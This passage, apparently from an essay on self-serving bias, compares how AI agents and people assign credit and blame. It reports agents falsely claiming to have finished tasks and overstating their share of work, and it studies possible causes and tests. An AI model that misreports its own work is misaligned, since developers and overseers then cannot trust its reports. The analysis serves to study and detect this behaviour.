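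A developer who only wants accurate reports may not need to know which account is right, since both predict that the training given to copy C would work. That training would have to include tasks that agents really do leave unfinished and use a log that they can't alter.

### The same pattern from different causes

The direction of agents' errors can't show that they share people's motives. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too low errs in the direction its owner would like, but it has no motive. Some of the pattern may also come from how researchers find the errors. Developers have more reason to complain when an agent falsely reports that it finished a task than when it did more than it reported, so studies that start from complaints will find mostly overstatement.

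Agents can also pick up a human pattern from human writing, so a model could excuse itself the way people do even when it has nothing to excuse. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in how language models explain failures, and traces it to the human text used to train them.

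In the foraging game, the agents' pattern matched people's on average but differed in its details. After a success, people took 0.042 more of the credit for each step by which their choice was riskier than their partner's, and agents took 0.049 more. After a failure, the increase in blame per step was larger than this in people, at 0.066, but smaller in agents, at 0.036. People who gave more weight to their partner's results also had a weaker self-serving bias, with a correlation of −0.25. In agents the correlation was −0.15, and it nearly disappeared when Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between the partners' choices.

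If agents and people responded in the same way to the same change in conditions, that would be better evidence of a shared cause than similar average claims. MBA students claimed less of their group's work after listing the other members, which suggests that they had been overlooking the others' work. Researchers could have an agent list its subagents before it estimates its own share of a job. If listing them did not lower its estimate, inattention to the subagents' work would be a less likely cause of any overclaiming.
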